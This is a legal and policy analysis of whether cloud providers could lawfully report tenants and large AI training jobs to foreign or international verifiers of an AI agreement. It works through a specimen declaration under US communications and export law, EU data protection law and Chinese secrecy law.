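# Declaring cloud customers and large computing jobs to foreign or international verifiers: privacy, data protection and secrecy law

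## What a cloud provider would declare, and the legal terms involved

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Many developers rent those chips from cloud companies, which keep records of who the customer is, who pays the bill, what the customer rented and for how long. If governments agreed to limit large-scale AI development, checking those records would be one of the more obvious ways to verify compliance. It is less clear whether a cloud company could lawfully give them to a foreign government or an international body. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China wrote the relevant statutes for other purposes, and the answer depends on where the chips are, whose names appear in the records and who receives them.

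Some people in the AI industry now support slowing AI development by agreement. In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan whose last step is coordination with authoritarian governments (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

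### Why an agreement might need the tenants' names

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse a limit they cannot check, because a state that holds back while its rivals carry on may fall behind. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it.

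*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) identifies two main things to check for: unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of operations (single arithmetic steps) that the chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that uses this measure, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

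Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). But satellite images don't show who rents the machines inside, and one site may house many customers. A developer could also split its work among several providers, or rent through subsidiaries, so that no single provider saw the total. Splitting the work has a drawback, since chips in different buildings exchange data more slowly. Still, only someone who receives customers' names and parent companies from all the providers can work out a developer's total.

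Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Tenant declarations provide the information to be checked in the first task. They also help with part of the second, because a verifier can compare the declared jobs with a data centre's known capacity and ask about any capacity they don't account for. They don't help a verifier find undeclared data centres.

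Not every proposal relies on such declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that five include reporting of computing use, while two have providers check the identity of their customers. Only one has both. The others rely more on inspectors, or on monitoring devices in and around the chips. Baker and colleagues expect those devices to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. Written declarations need no new hardware, but a provider can file a false one, so they have to be combined with inspections or some other check. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set legal frictions aside.

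### The chemical weapons model

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, private companies already report to an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Article VI requires each member state to declare its relevant chemicals and facilities within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it, file again every year, and let inspectors in (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*). The article also requires the inspectorate to avoid undue intrusion and to follow a separate annex on confidential information.

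States bear these duties, but companies own many of the plants. OPCW guidance on national implementation therefore stresses that each state must write the Convention's obligations into its own law and designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other member states.

In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain chemicals to supply information on request and to admit inspectors. The national authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It collects their figures through a secure database and files the country's declarations with the OPCW, whose inspectors then visit some of the declared sites. They made five routine visits in 2025. In the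 United States, companies report to the Department of Commerce, and the State Department forwards the declarations to the OPCW. In both countries, companies report to their own government under domestic law and never have to decide whether they may send information to a foreign body.

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that declared activities for 2024, 21 of them late. The United States, China, Germany and Ireland are among the 90.

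The comparison with cloud computing is weaker than it looks in one respect, because a chemical company mostly declares what it made, used, imported or exported itself, while a cloud provider would be declaring its customers' work. A customer's contract may limit what the provider can pass on, and the customer's employees may have statutory rights over their own details. A chemical maker reporting its annual output faces far fewer of these restrictions.

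### Who holds which records

A provider is any company that rents out computing power. It may be the operator of a data centre or a reseller, which buys capacity from an operator and rents it to its own customers. The tenant is the customer, usually a company, that rents the computing power. If the tenant rents through a reseller, the operator's records may name only the reseller, and the tenant's name will be in the reseller's records.

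A declaration is a report that a provider must make, under an agreement or a law, about its facilities, customers or large computing jobs. The verifier is the foreign government or international body that receives or checks the declaration. If the agreement follows the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a national authority collects declarations from companies and passes them to the verifier.

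Providers hold two sorts of information, and the law often treats them differently. Customer content is what the tenant stores or processes: training data, code, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Everything else is a record about the tenant, such as its name, invoices or login history. The large-job record is the most important of these for an AI agreement. It covers one big computing job and gives the chips used, the dates, the chip-hours and the estimated operations, but none of the code or data that the job processed. A chip-hour is one chip running, or reserved, for one hour.

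### The specimen declaration

Suppose a company rents 16,384 accelerators, as the trade calls AI chips, for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose also that the job achieves 40% of the rated speed; engineers call this share utilisation. The sums are short:

- 90 days × 24 hours = 2,160 hours
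- 16,384 chips × 2,160 hours = 35,389,440 chip-hours, or about 35.4 million
- 35,389,440 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.27 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 1.27 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is a large job by any of the proposed standards. It fits Baker and colleagues' description of large-scale use as thousands of chips for multiple months. It uses about five times the 10²⁵ operations that Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024, and 51 times the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. At this rate the cluster would pass the draft's lower threshold after 25 minutes and its upper limit after about 42 hours. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so buying a cluster of this size would have cost around half a billion dollars, which helps explain why a company would rent.

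The utilisation figure is the least certain number in the calculation, since the provider may not know it. At 30% utilisation the total falls to 3.8 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it rises to 6.4 × 10²⁵. Neither total is close to the limit, so the verifier could rely on a rough estimate of utilisation for a job this big.

The declaration has nine fields, some of which existing rules already require from providers in other settings. The last column gives an initial classification of the fields under EU law, which defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Information about a company alone is normally not personal data.

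| Field | What the verifier learns from it | Personal data in EU law? |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Who rents the chips | Normally no |
| Parent company | Whether several tenants belong to one group | Normally no |
| Named contact | Whom to ask about the job | Yes |
| Billing email | Where the invoices go | Yes, if the address identifies a person |
| Payment source | Who really pays | Usually no for a company account; yes for a card in an employee's name |
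| Login IP addresses | Roughly where the users connect from | Often, if someone can link the address to a person |
| Site | Which data centre ran the job | Normally no |
| Dates | When the job ran | Normally no |
| Chip-hours | How big the job was | Normally no |

The list includes neither estimated operations nor customer content. The verifier would calculate the operations from the chip-hours and the chip model, and could take the chip model from the provider's separate declaration of its facilities.

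The law that applies to the nine fields varies by place, so the specimen has three versions. In each, the verifier is either an international body or a government foreign to the place where the job runs.

- Version A: a US provider runs the job in its Irish data centre for a German tenant.
- Version B: the same job runs in Virginia.
- Version C: the same job runs at a Chinese provider in China.

Version A is the most legally complicated because the machines and probably some of the records are in Ireland, the named contact is likely to be an employee in Germany, and the provider is an American company subject to American law. Version B removes the Irish site, and version C removes the American company.

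### Four kinds of rule

At least four bodies of rules, often grouped together as "privacy law", could stop the specimen declaration, and they protect different parties.

Communications privacy laws apply to companies that carry or store other people's messages and files. The main one for American cloud providers is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. These laws generally protect content more strictly than records about the customer, and the rules can differ greatly depending on whether the recipient is a government. The laws can protect corporate customers as well as individuals, so they may cover a file that contains no person's name.

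Data protection law applies to personal data, including a business contact's name and work email, whether or not the company holding the data carries anyone's messages. The main EU statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a provider to have a legal basis, meaning a ground that the law recognises, for each use or disclosure of personal data. The GDPR lists six, including the person's consent and a legal obligation on the company. Sending personal data from the EU to a country outside it or to an international organisation is called a transfer and needs its own legal ground.

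A provider can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If an Irish statute required providers to report their tenants to an office in Dublin, it could supply the legal basis for that report, but sending the contact's name on to a verifier abroad would still need its own justification. Putting the verifier's headquarters in the EU, where the OPCW has its own, would not remove that need, because the transfer rules cover international organisations wherever they are based.

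State secrecy laws and data-export controls, including China's Data Security Law of 2021, protect the state, and neither the tenant nor its employees can waive them. These rules may cover records that don't identify anyone, such as the location and size of a computing cluster, if the government considers them sensitive.

Private confidentiality comes from contracts and trade secret law. A tenant may well not want its rivals to learn that it has just spent 90 days on a job of this size, since they would learn a good deal about its plans from the dates and chip-hours alone. The tenant can waive this kind of confidentiality by releasing the provider from its promise.

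A remedy for one of the four may not resolve the others. Deleting the contact's name, the billing email and the IP addresses would remove most of the personal data from version A, but it would leave the dates and chip-hours, and so the tenant's commercial secrets. In version C, even if the tenant consented in writing to the whole declaration, the provider would still need whatever approval the Chinese state requires.

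## Choosing the fields: what existing rules demand and what a provider can see

All nine fields of the specimen come from records that a provider can keep without opening the tenant's files. Whether they are the right fields depends partly on how much such records reveal about a computing job and on what governments already ask for. Since 2024 the United States has proposed or adopted four rules that concern the users of advanced AI chips, each with different requirements.

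### What a provider can see without opening customer content

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of what providers could tell a regulator about their customers' work. They identify two useful properties of a job, its type (such as training a model or running a finished one) and the amount of computing it consumes. They argue that providers could probably establish both from information they largely hold already. Every provider has billing records and some basic technical data on how customers use its hardware.

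A provider can establish a job's size more easily than its type. It charges for chips and hours, so it knows the specimen's 35.4 million chip-hours without measuring anything. That figure also limits how many operations the job could have performed. At full rated speed for all 90 days, the cluster would perform 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times the estimate at 40% utilisation. This ceiling assumes 16-bit numbers, and it would double with 8-bit numbers because an H100 processes them about twice as fast. The tenant's code determines which the chips use, and the provider normally can't see that code.

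Billing data can also overstate the size of a job, because a tenant that reserves 16,384 chips and leaves half of them idle may pay the same as one that uses them all. The electricity meter would show the difference. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the specimen's chips alone would need about 11.5 megawatts at full load.

A provider can tell the type of job from how the chips work together. In training, thousands of chips work on one model in step. Each calculates for a short while, then they exchange results before starting the next round. The network inside the building therefore carries heavy traffic at regular intervals, and power use dips while the chips wait for one another. The job also periodically saves a copy of the model to storage in case of a crash. In inference, which means serving a finished model to users, smaller groups of chips each run their own copy of the model, requests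 come in from the internet, and the load tends to rise and fall with users' daily routines.

These signs have become harder to read since 2024. Developers now put much of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Making the attempts is inference, so a large part of such a training run looks like ordinary service to users, except that few requests come from outside. Some operators also smooth out swings in power use to protect the electricity grid, which makes power use a less reliable sign. A tenant that wanted to conceal its workload could also pad its network traffic. Heim and colleagues had already listed evasion as an unsolved problem in classifying jobs.

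The specimen has no field for the type of job, which is a gap if the agreement limits only training. Ninety days of inference on 16,384 chips could produce the same nine entries as a prohibited training run. The verifier would have to ask the provider which it was, and the provider would either judge from traffic and power data or rely on the tenant's word.

At present, a provider could check finer details only with direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues give two examples, the kind of data used in training and whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation on the model. An agreement that regulated such things would need inspectors or new technology, and a longer declaration form wouldn't help.

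### What encryption and resellers hide

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit. The provider can't read the data it carries, but it still sees how much moves, when, and between which addresses. Confidential computing also protects data in use, with hardware that prevents the provider's staff from reading code, data and model weights while the chip is processing them. The H100 has a confidential computing mode that switches off its performance counters, which removes one way of estimating utilisation. The provider can still see the number of chips, the hours and the power use, so it would still be able to fill in every field of the specimen.

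Heim and colleagues suggest that, after more research, tenants could use confidential computing to prove particular facts about a job to a verifier without revealing anything else about it.

A reseller can hide more from the operator of a data centre than encryption does. The operator may know only the reseller's name, while the reseller knows the tenant but may have no access to the power and network data. The operator's records may show one large customer when a reseller has divided the cluster among forty tenants, or several unrelated customers when one tenant has rented through several resellers. An agreement would have to place the duty to declare on both companies, or require resellers to give the operator their tenants' names.

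A developer computing in its own data centre has no separate tenant and needs no billing email. Some leading AI companies run their own facilities or have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover this internal use, so that a developer can't avoid them by not naming itself as a customer. For such a developer, most of the identity fields in the specimen would be trivial, and the dates and chip-hours would provide nearly all the information.

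### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

The longest list of fields comes from a rule that the United States proposed and apparently never adopted. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would require American companies that sell infrastructure as a service (rented raw computing power) to identify their foreign customers and report certain training runs.

The identification duty resembled the checks that banks make on new clients. The provider would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. American providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers made similar checks, which addressed the problem of an operator knowing only the reseller and not the customer.

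The proposed reporting duty applied when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist in malicious cyber activity. The provider would have 15 days to send the government the customer's identity details and information on the training run, including its estimated operations and dates. These fields cover much of the specimen, but the proposal also asked for a street address and telephone number, and it asked for the number of operations where the specimen has chip-hours. The proposal did not cover domestic customers, although Heim and colleagues recommended that providers also record and validate those whose computing use reached the scale of the most advanced models.

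The proposal's duty to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its identification duty came from an order of January 2021, which the revocation left in place. Critics had disputed whether the reporting duty was compatible with American privacy law. Commerce had adopted neither duty by the time of the revocation, and no final version seems to have followed. The proposal is therefore useful as a model for drafting, but a provider can't cite it as authority for disclosing anything.

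### Customer lists in exchange for chips

Two other American rules require information about cloud customers as a condition of buying chips. Both come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an existing scheme for trusted foreign buyers to include data centres in specified countries. An approved data centre could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but its operator had to satisfy the bureau about its security and business. The bureau asked applicants for a list of current and potential customers, unless a law prohibited them from supplying one.

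That exception let an operator apply with an incomplete list and an explanation. American officials were allowing for the possibility that another country's law would keep the names from them. A verifier under an AI agreement could hardly accept incomplete lists so readily, since a state could then hide its tenants just by passing a secrecy law.

The customer list may no longer be in force. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and divided the data-centre scheme into "universal" and "national" approvals. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations. In August 2026 the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters, still required holders of a universal approval to give 60 days' notice before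 moving chips between countries. It also required some holders to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power out of certain locations.

In November 2026 the bureau formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and, in the same document, amended the part of the regulations that contains the approval scheme. The universal and national approvals presumably ended with the rule that created them. The original scheme predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so it could have survived, but the summary of the November rule doesn't mention it. An operator would be unwise to treat the customer list as a continuing duty or permission.

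The other rule, from January 2026, sets conditions for licences to export chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). A product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and a third-party laboratory must test every shipment before export. The final recipient must also run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

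Those checks require the buyer to find out who its users are. A separate condition requires the applicant to give the US government a list of remote end users, but only those located or headquartered in named countries. The Chinese buyer has the names but the exporter applies for the licence, so the names must pass from the buyer to the exporter and then to the bureau in Washington. Chinese law may limit what the buyer can provide.

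### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a foreign company that couldn't buy a restricted American chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and judges that the new rule considerably narrows the earlier position but does not fully reverse it.

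The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre serving certain foreign companies on a significant scale. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries in the group, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the public can still comment.

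A significant scale means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An 8-bit calculation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one, so a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers gets the same score either way. For the chips in the specimen, at 16 bits:

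- 1,000 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 16,000 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips
- 16,384 chips × 16,000 ≈ 262 million TPP, or about 22 times the threshold

A real H100 is slightly slower than the round figure, which brings the threshold to about 758 chips.

TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, regardless of how long the tenant keeps them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts total operations instead. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, so a tenant could break the treaty without ever exceeding the American threshold. A large tenant could also exceed that threshold for an afternoon without doing anything the treaty prohibits. A verifier that copied the American test would therefore also need the dates of each rental to check compliance with the treaty.

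The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing across linked buildings. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing for customers from the listed countries separate, and says the industry should comment on the method for adding up the total.

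The rule also applies to chips after they are sold. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts serving companies from the listed countries above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use. Foreign-made servers are covered even if American chips make up only a small part of their value. The rule therefore covers operators with neither an American owner nor an American site. Data centres that already served such companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

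### What operators must know and what they must tell

Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them, and the November rule shows how much the two can differ. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This duty to know goes further than the licence test, which looks only at where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The test also counts indirect access to the chips, so knowing a reseller's name isn't enough.

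An operator also cannot protect itself by not asking. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a company has deliberately avoided the facts.

Chip exporters have traced parent companies for some time. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, from June 2026, reports the bureau's position that exporting chips to any company with a Chinese parent required a licence even before the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule applies a similar test to companies that rent chips.

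To apply one exemption from the licence requirement, operators have to know what kind of system a tenant is training. The exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. Power and traffic records would be poor evidence that a Chinese tenant is training a recommender rather than a language model. Without access to the tenant's code, the operator would have to rely largely on what the tenant tells it.

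The duty to report is much narrower. An operator that needs a licence must apply for one, which reveals the customer. If every customer falls outside the listed countries or below the threshold, the rule's summary describes no routine report on them, and the operator keeps its findings in its files. The export regulations generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, and the bureau can ask to see them.

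The rule does create one regular report, but it covers the movement of chips, not the people who rent them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Morrison Foerster notes that the reporting duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips.

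In version A of the specimen, the provider in Ireland would have to find out who owns the German tenant. If the ultimate parent is German and no listed country is involved, the provider records this and sends nothing to Washington. If the ultimate parent is Chinese, the job is 22 times over the threshold and the provider needs a licence, which the bureau will consider case by case. Version B probably falls outside the new control, which the bureau aims at overseas data centres. In version C, the chips themselves would need a licence to enter China if they came under American controls, and the January 2026 conditions could apply.

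All of this information goes to the US government, which is a foreign government for a provider in Ireland, so the American rules already raise on a smaller scale the question that an AI agreement would raise everywhere. So far, the evidence of conflict with foreign law consists of warnings and precautions, such as the customer-list exception of 2024. Heim and colleagues add that international cooperation will have to deal with privacy problems in data centres around the world, and that oversight may affect American providers' ability to sell to foreign public bodies. The November rule could worsen the conflict, because the US government says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

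### Which fields the verifier could do without

American export officials mainly want to know who is using the chips, because their rules treat a Chinese-owned tenant differently from a German-owned one. A verifier of a limit on AI development wants to know how much computing each developer uses, whatever its nationality. It needs the names of the company and its parent to add up a developer's jobs across providers. It also needs the site, dates and chip-hours to compare the jobs with the data centre's capacity.

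The other four fields mostly help confirm that the tenant is who it claims to be. A payment from an unexpected bank or logins from an unexpected country may expose a front company. The provider can make these checks itself and keep the evidence, as it must when it traces ownership under the November rule. The verifier would then receive a company name and a statement that the provider had checked it. Login addresses are weak evidence because a user can disguise them cheaply with a virtual private network.

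Leaving these fields out means the verifier never sees the payment source and has to trust the provider's check. A provider earning hundreds of millions from one customer has little reason to check carefully. The agreement could address this by letting inspectors examine the retained records for a sample of jobs, or when they have grounds for suspicion. Far fewer people's details would leave the provider than if every declaration included them.

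The fields that can be dropped are also the most likely to contain personal data. The remaining fields are mostly facts about companies, but the dates and chip-hours are commercially sensitive, and a verifier could accept them in a coarser form. At 40% utilisation, the draft treaty's upper limit corresponds to about 694,000 chip-hours on the specimen's chips. The specimen's figure is so far above this that a broad range would show the job had passed the limit just as well as an exact number. Jobs close to the limit would need more precision.

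The table lists each field under its most distinctive category, though some fields belong to several. American communications law may treat the whole file as records about a customer.

| Field | Main category | Closest American rule | Could the verifier do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | Company fact | 2024 proposal; customer lists | No, unless a consistent code replaces it |
| Parent company | Company fact | November 2026 rule | No, because a group can rent through subsidiaries |
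| Named contact | Personal data | 2024 proposal, in part | Yes; the provider can forward questions |
| Billing email | Personal data, unless it is a shared mailbox | 2024 proposal | Yes |
| Payment source | Company fact; personal data for an employee's card | 2024 proposal | Yes, if the provider checks it and keeps the record |
| Login IP addresses | Communications record, and often personal data | 2024 proposal | Yes, except in an investigation |
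| Site | Company fact, about the provider | November 2026 rule | No, if inspectors are to compare jobs with capacity |
| Dates | Trade secret | 2024 proposal | No, but weeks may do in place of days |
| Chip-hours | Trade secret | 2024 proposal, as operations | No, but a range may do for very large jobs |

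## Clearing the declaration under United States law

In version B of the specimen, an American provider runs the job in Virginia for the German tenant. The American statute most likely to stop the declaration is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, when many companies rented time on someone else's computer. In the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, section 2702 limits what a provider may disclose voluntarily, section 2703 sets out how American authorities can compel disclosure, and section 2711 defines some of the terms.

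On a plain reading of these sections, the provider may give the specimen declaration to a foreign government but not to the US Commerce Department. Most people would expect nearly the opposite, and this result depends on several definitions.

### Whether the Act covers a company that rents out AI chips

The Act applies to companies that carry messages and to companies that offer a "remote computing service". OpenJurist's *18 USC 2711* defines the latter as storing or processing data "to the public" over an electronic network. Renting out chips over the internet seems to fit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Stored Communications Act*, a chapter of a manual for prosecutors from around 2009, cites a congressional report that described such services as essentially time-sharing. A tenant that rents 16,384 chips for 90 days is doing much the same thing on a larger scale.

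The words "to the public" are more open to dispute. According to the manual, a service is public if anyone who follows the procedures and pays the fee, however high, can use it. It is not public if the provider offers it only to people with whom it has a special relationship, as an employer does with staff email. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), UOP, an oil-technology company, gave outside consultants accounts on its own email system and later passed their emails to the *Wall Street Journal*. The consultants sued and lost because UOP did not offer email to the public.

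A provider that advertises clusters on its website clearly serves the public. A company that builds a data centre for a single AI developer under a negotiated contract, or an operator that deals with only two or three resellers, might not. If it doesn't, the Act would not limit what it could disclose, even the tenant's files. This exception could matter more for AI than for ordinary cloud computing, since some of the largest clusters have only one customer. But no court seems to have decided how the exception applies to such clusters, so a provider that relied on it would be taking a risk.

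The tenant's nationality makes no difference. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Act protected the emails of an Indian citizen whose account was on American servers. The German tenant in version B can therefore expect the same protection as an American one.

### Which fields are content and which are records

The Act defines content as information about the substance or meaning of a communication. The Justice Department's manual describes it as the actual files in a customer's account. Training data and code would count. Model weights probably would too, because section 2702 covers material that a computer creates by processing what the customer sent. If the tenant runs a chatbot on the cluster, users' conversations with it are also content. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that both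 prompts and responses qualify, and that a warrant served on OpenAI suggests federal investigators agree.

The specimen declaration contains none of this. Its nine fields are what the Act calls "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber", which covers everything except content. This includes records about companies as well as people, so even a statement that a German company used 35.4 million chip-hours is a customer record.

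A field for the type of job would be harder to classify. If the provider inferred from power and traffic data that the job was training, it would be reporting how its own machines behaved. But a statement that the tenant was training a model on medical scans would come much closer to the substance of the tenant's data.

Section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, further divides records by how an American authority can obtain them. A subpoena is enough for six listed items, including the customer's name, the length of service and the means of payment. For other records, the authority generally needs a court order or a warrant, unless the customer consents. The table applies these rules to the specimen. Some entries are judgments because the list dates from the dial-up era.

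| Field | How section 2703 classifies it | Minimum that a US authority needs without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | Listed, as name | Subpoena |
| Parent company | Other record | Court order |
| Named contact | Probably listed, as part of the subscriber's identity | Probably a subpoena |
| Billing email | Probably listed, as part of the subscriber's identity | Probably a subpoena |
| Payment source | Listed, as source of payment | Subpoena |
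| Login IP addresses | Listed, as temporarily assigned network addresses | Subpoena, though some dispute this |
| Site | Other record, once linked to a customer | Court order |
| Dates | Listed, as start date and length of service | Subpoena |
| Chip-hours | Probably other record, as a usage log | Probably a court order |

A court order of this kind would be no use for routine declarations. To get one, the authority must give the judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation, and a tenant that has declared a lawful job is not under criminal investigation.

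### Why a foreign verifier may be easier to tell than Washington

Section 2702 has separate bans for content and records. A provider may not knowingly disclose content "to any person or entity" unless an exception applies. For records, the ban covers disclosure only "to any governmental entity". That phrase, as defined in the text reproduced in FindLaw's *Definitions for chapter*, includes departments and agencies of the United States, the states and their subdivisions. Neither the German government nor an international organisation is any of these.

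The Act's limits on disclosure therefore depend on who receives the information as well as what it contains. The provider could send the nine fields to a verifier in Vienna without breaking the Act, but it would need a subpoena, an order or the tenant's consent to send them to the Commerce Department.

The Justice Department's manual supports this reading, advising prosecutors that a public provider may freely disclose records to anyone except a government entity. *Privacy*, part of a legal guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, interprets section 2702 the same way for private recipients but adds that constitutional limits apply when a disclosure reveals a user's identity. American providers have also long answered some foreign police requests for basic account records on this basis.

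But Swire and Daskal, two specialists in cross-border data law, explain that a provider generally can't give content to a foreign government, even when that government's own law compels the disclosure. To inspect the tenant's code, a verifier would need the tenant's consent or a change in American law.

The main textual argument against the permissive reading comes from the CLOUD Act of 2018, which allowed the United States to make agreements under which foreign governments can send orders directly to American providers. The Act also added an exception to section 2702 that permits disclosure of records to a foreign government under such an agreement. In FindLaw's text of the statute, the new exception comes immediately after an older one for "any person other than a governmental entity". If providers could already give records to any foreign government, the new exception would have been pointless,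 and courts prefer to read statutes so that every clause has some effect.

However, Congress added an almost identical exception for content, where providers did need one, and may have repeated it for records to remove any doubt. A redundant exception is also weak evidence for extending a ban beyond the definition Congress wrote. Congress's published findings for the amendment, reproduced in the U.S. Code, refer to foreign orders for data that American law "may prohibit" providers from disclosing. It is unclear from them whether this means content, records or both.

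A provider doesn't need an exception to disclose records to a foreign state, because the ban on disclosing them names only American bodies. It therefore doesn't matter that the older exception, which covers disclosure to a "person", seems not to include foreign states. The Act's definition of a person lists individuals, companies and American officials but no foreign governments.

The permissive reading is probably correct, but no court seems to have tested it on anything like a standing arrangement to report customers abroad. It would be weakest if the United States belonged to the international body and the treaty gave every member access to all declarations. A customer could then make quite a good argument that the provider was knowingly disclosing the customer's records to the US government through that body.

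Congress could close the gap by adding foreign governments to the definition. The best-known recent bill on customer records, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would instead have stopped American agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need legal process to get. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

Agreements under the CLOUD Act would do little to help a verifier. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* explains that they cover cases involving "serious crimes" and that requests may not target US persons. A verifier needs routine declarations about lawful jobs, and many of the cloud customers would be American.

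### The 2024 dispute over emergency powers

The Commerce Department faced the ban on disclosure to American agencies in January 2024, when it proposed that providers report foreign customers' large training runs. It based the proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the president broad control over foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued that the reporting duty conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. Salgado had run Google's law enforcement and security department, and Litt had been the chief lawyer for the director of national intelligence. They pointed out that the proposal's definition of a cloud provider closely matched the Act's definition of a remote computing service, so the rule would require companies to do what the Act prohibited.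 A regulation can't override a statute. The emergency powers law is also a statute, but they argued that the Stored Communications Act, which is more specific and which Congress passed nine years later, must take precedence over its general terms.

A few days later CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the same objection in its formal comment to the department. It added that a declared national emergency does not fall within the Act's emergency exception, which requires a danger of death or serious physical injury. CDT also thought that obtaining the login IP addresses might require a court order, even though the Act lists network addresses among the items available by subpoena. It did not object under the Act to the part of the proposal that only required providers to collect and keep customers' details, though it criticised that part on privacy grounds. A duty to collect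 these details is therefore compatible with the Act, but a conflict arises when the provider has to send them to the government.

The department could have made a better defence than its critics acknowledged. The emergency powers law expressly lets the president require anyone to furnish reports on the transactions it covers, so it is fairly specific about reporting. Section 2703 also protects providers from lawsuits when they disclose information under a "statutory authorization", a phrase Congress added in 2002. And section 2702 permits any disclosure that is "necessarily incident to the rendition of the service". If a provider can't lawfully rent out a cluster without filing a report, the report is arguably part of providing the service.

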